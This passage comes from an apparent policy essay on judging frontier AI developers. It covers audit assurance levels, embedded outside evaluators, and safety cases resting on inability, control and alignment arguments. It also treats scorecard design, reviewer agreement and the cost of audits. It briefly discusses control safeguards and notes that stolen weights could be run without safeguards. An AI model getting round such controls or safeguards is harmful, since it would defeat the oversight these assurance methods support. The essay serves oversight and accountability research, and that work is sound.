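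The levels are useful because they show what an audit could have missed. A finding of "no evidence of dangerous abilities" after three weeks of testing means little if the company could have hidden a more capable model. But companies may advertise the level alone, as software contractors did with the CMM, and most customers would take "AAL-2 audited" for a safety rating.

Two developers have since brought outside evaluators into their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would each work within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information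 and ask for delays.

This is far better access than reviewers for any public scorecard have. OpenAI's arrangement still falls short of AAL-3, which would let the auditor examine any system or decision. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners answer to a regulator that can insist they stay. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid offending the company.

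### Arguing that one system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Safety-critical industries use such arguments, and AI researchers have adapted them. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that a safety case for frontier AI typically uses:

- Inability: the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause the harm.
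- Control: safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had those abilities.
- Alignment: the model is unlikely to try to cause the harm.

A safety case is better suited than a company score to deciding whether to release a model. If the safety case depends on tests of the version customers will use, but the company tested a different version, the case fails. In a composite score, a good whistleblowing policy could offset that mistake.

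A safety case also shows how long its conclusion is likely to hold. METR agreed with Anthropic that risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so in effect the argument from limited abilities was stronger than the arguments from control and alignment. That argument might fail for the next model even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same, and a grade for the company's safety practice would not show this.

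The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer usually writes it and chooses the evidence. A persuasive case may still leave out an important way for things to go wrong, so outside experts have to look for gaps. Safety cases are also hard to compare. Two developers may argue on different grounds that their systems are safe, which doesn't help a buyer choose between the systems.

A sound argument about one system can also mislead people about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness". An auditor may find a company's main product well protected while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards. Similarly, a company can protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

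A regulator therefore needs both a safety case for the system awaiting release and an audit of the company, which helps show how far to trust the people who wrote the case. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining the two in an "organizational safety and security case", but say that researchers still have to work out how.

### Designing a better scorecard

The simplest way to keep an average from hiding a weakness is to publish a profile of separate grades instead. The Future of Life Institute could keep its domain grades and drop the overall grade. Journalists would probably calculate their own overall grades, though, and companies would advertise their best domain grade. Google DeepMind, which has a C overall, could cite its B- for information sharing.

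A profile also takes longer to read. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, suggests a way to keep the message simple. Posting the scores reduced purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. An AI scorecard could publish a full profile for experts and a short warning for everyone else, such as "no outside testing before release". Its makers would have to be very sure of the facts before issuing a warning.

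Floors, or minimum required scores, prevent a company from offsetting the lack of an essential practice with good marks elsewhere, but they can easily fail every company. If a buyer had required at least a C- in every domain in July 2026, no company would have passed, because none got more than a D+ for existential safety. That might be the right result for a regulator, but it would leave the buyer without a supplier. A badly chosen floor would also repeat the CMM's mistake of failing a good organisation over one unimportant item. Designers should set few floors, and only for practices that other practices clearly depend on, such as the safety team's authority to delay a release.

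Publishing how much reviewers disagree would help readers ignore meaningless differences between scores. For the 2025 transparency index, two people separately scored each of the 1,300 marks and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies averaged about 31 points out of 100 before they responded to their scores. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) would be about 0.75, which is good.

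The Future of Life Institute could publish its reviewers' grades without names, but a company might guess who gave it an F if only three people graded a domain. Publishing only the lowest and highest grades would reveal less. Makers of composite scores could also publish the range of ranks each company gets under different reasonable weights. This would take little work, but it would attract fewer headlines because many neighbouring companies would be tied. The range of ranks would not reveal mistakes in the underlying marks.

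Such mistakes are common, even when the evidence is public. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for information about six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that human researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight. Companies could then respond, and their corrections and new disclosures raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. A scorecard without a similar step could easily be wrong by more than the gap between two companies. But a company with more staff can contest more of its scores, so the makers should publish the scores from before and after companies respond.

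Scorecards also have to change as AI changes, which makes trends hard to follow. Scorers can keep a core of old indicators and report its results separately, or they can score companies under both the old and new rules for one round, which takes extra work. Either method would have shown more clearly how much transparency fell in 2025.

The most valuable change would be to give separate marks for what a company has written, what someone has verified, and what harm has followed. Anthropic could have received a high mark for promising classifiers against weapons misuse and a low one for the eleven-month gap in using them. Many of the marks for verification and harm would be blank at first, and a blank should mean "unknown", not zero. Companies might then prefer a blank to a bad mark. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without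 a good reason, as financial auditors do.

Verifying marks through audits would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. At those prices, auditing all nine companies in the AI Safety Index once would cost $2.7 million to $5.4 million at AAL-1 and at least $9 million at AAL-2. That is a small expense for the largest developers but a large one for a nonprofit that publishes a scorecard twice a year.

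If each developer pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, as some CMM appraisers were. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and that contracts be standardized so companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A government could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself, but it would need to keep its political interests out of the choice.
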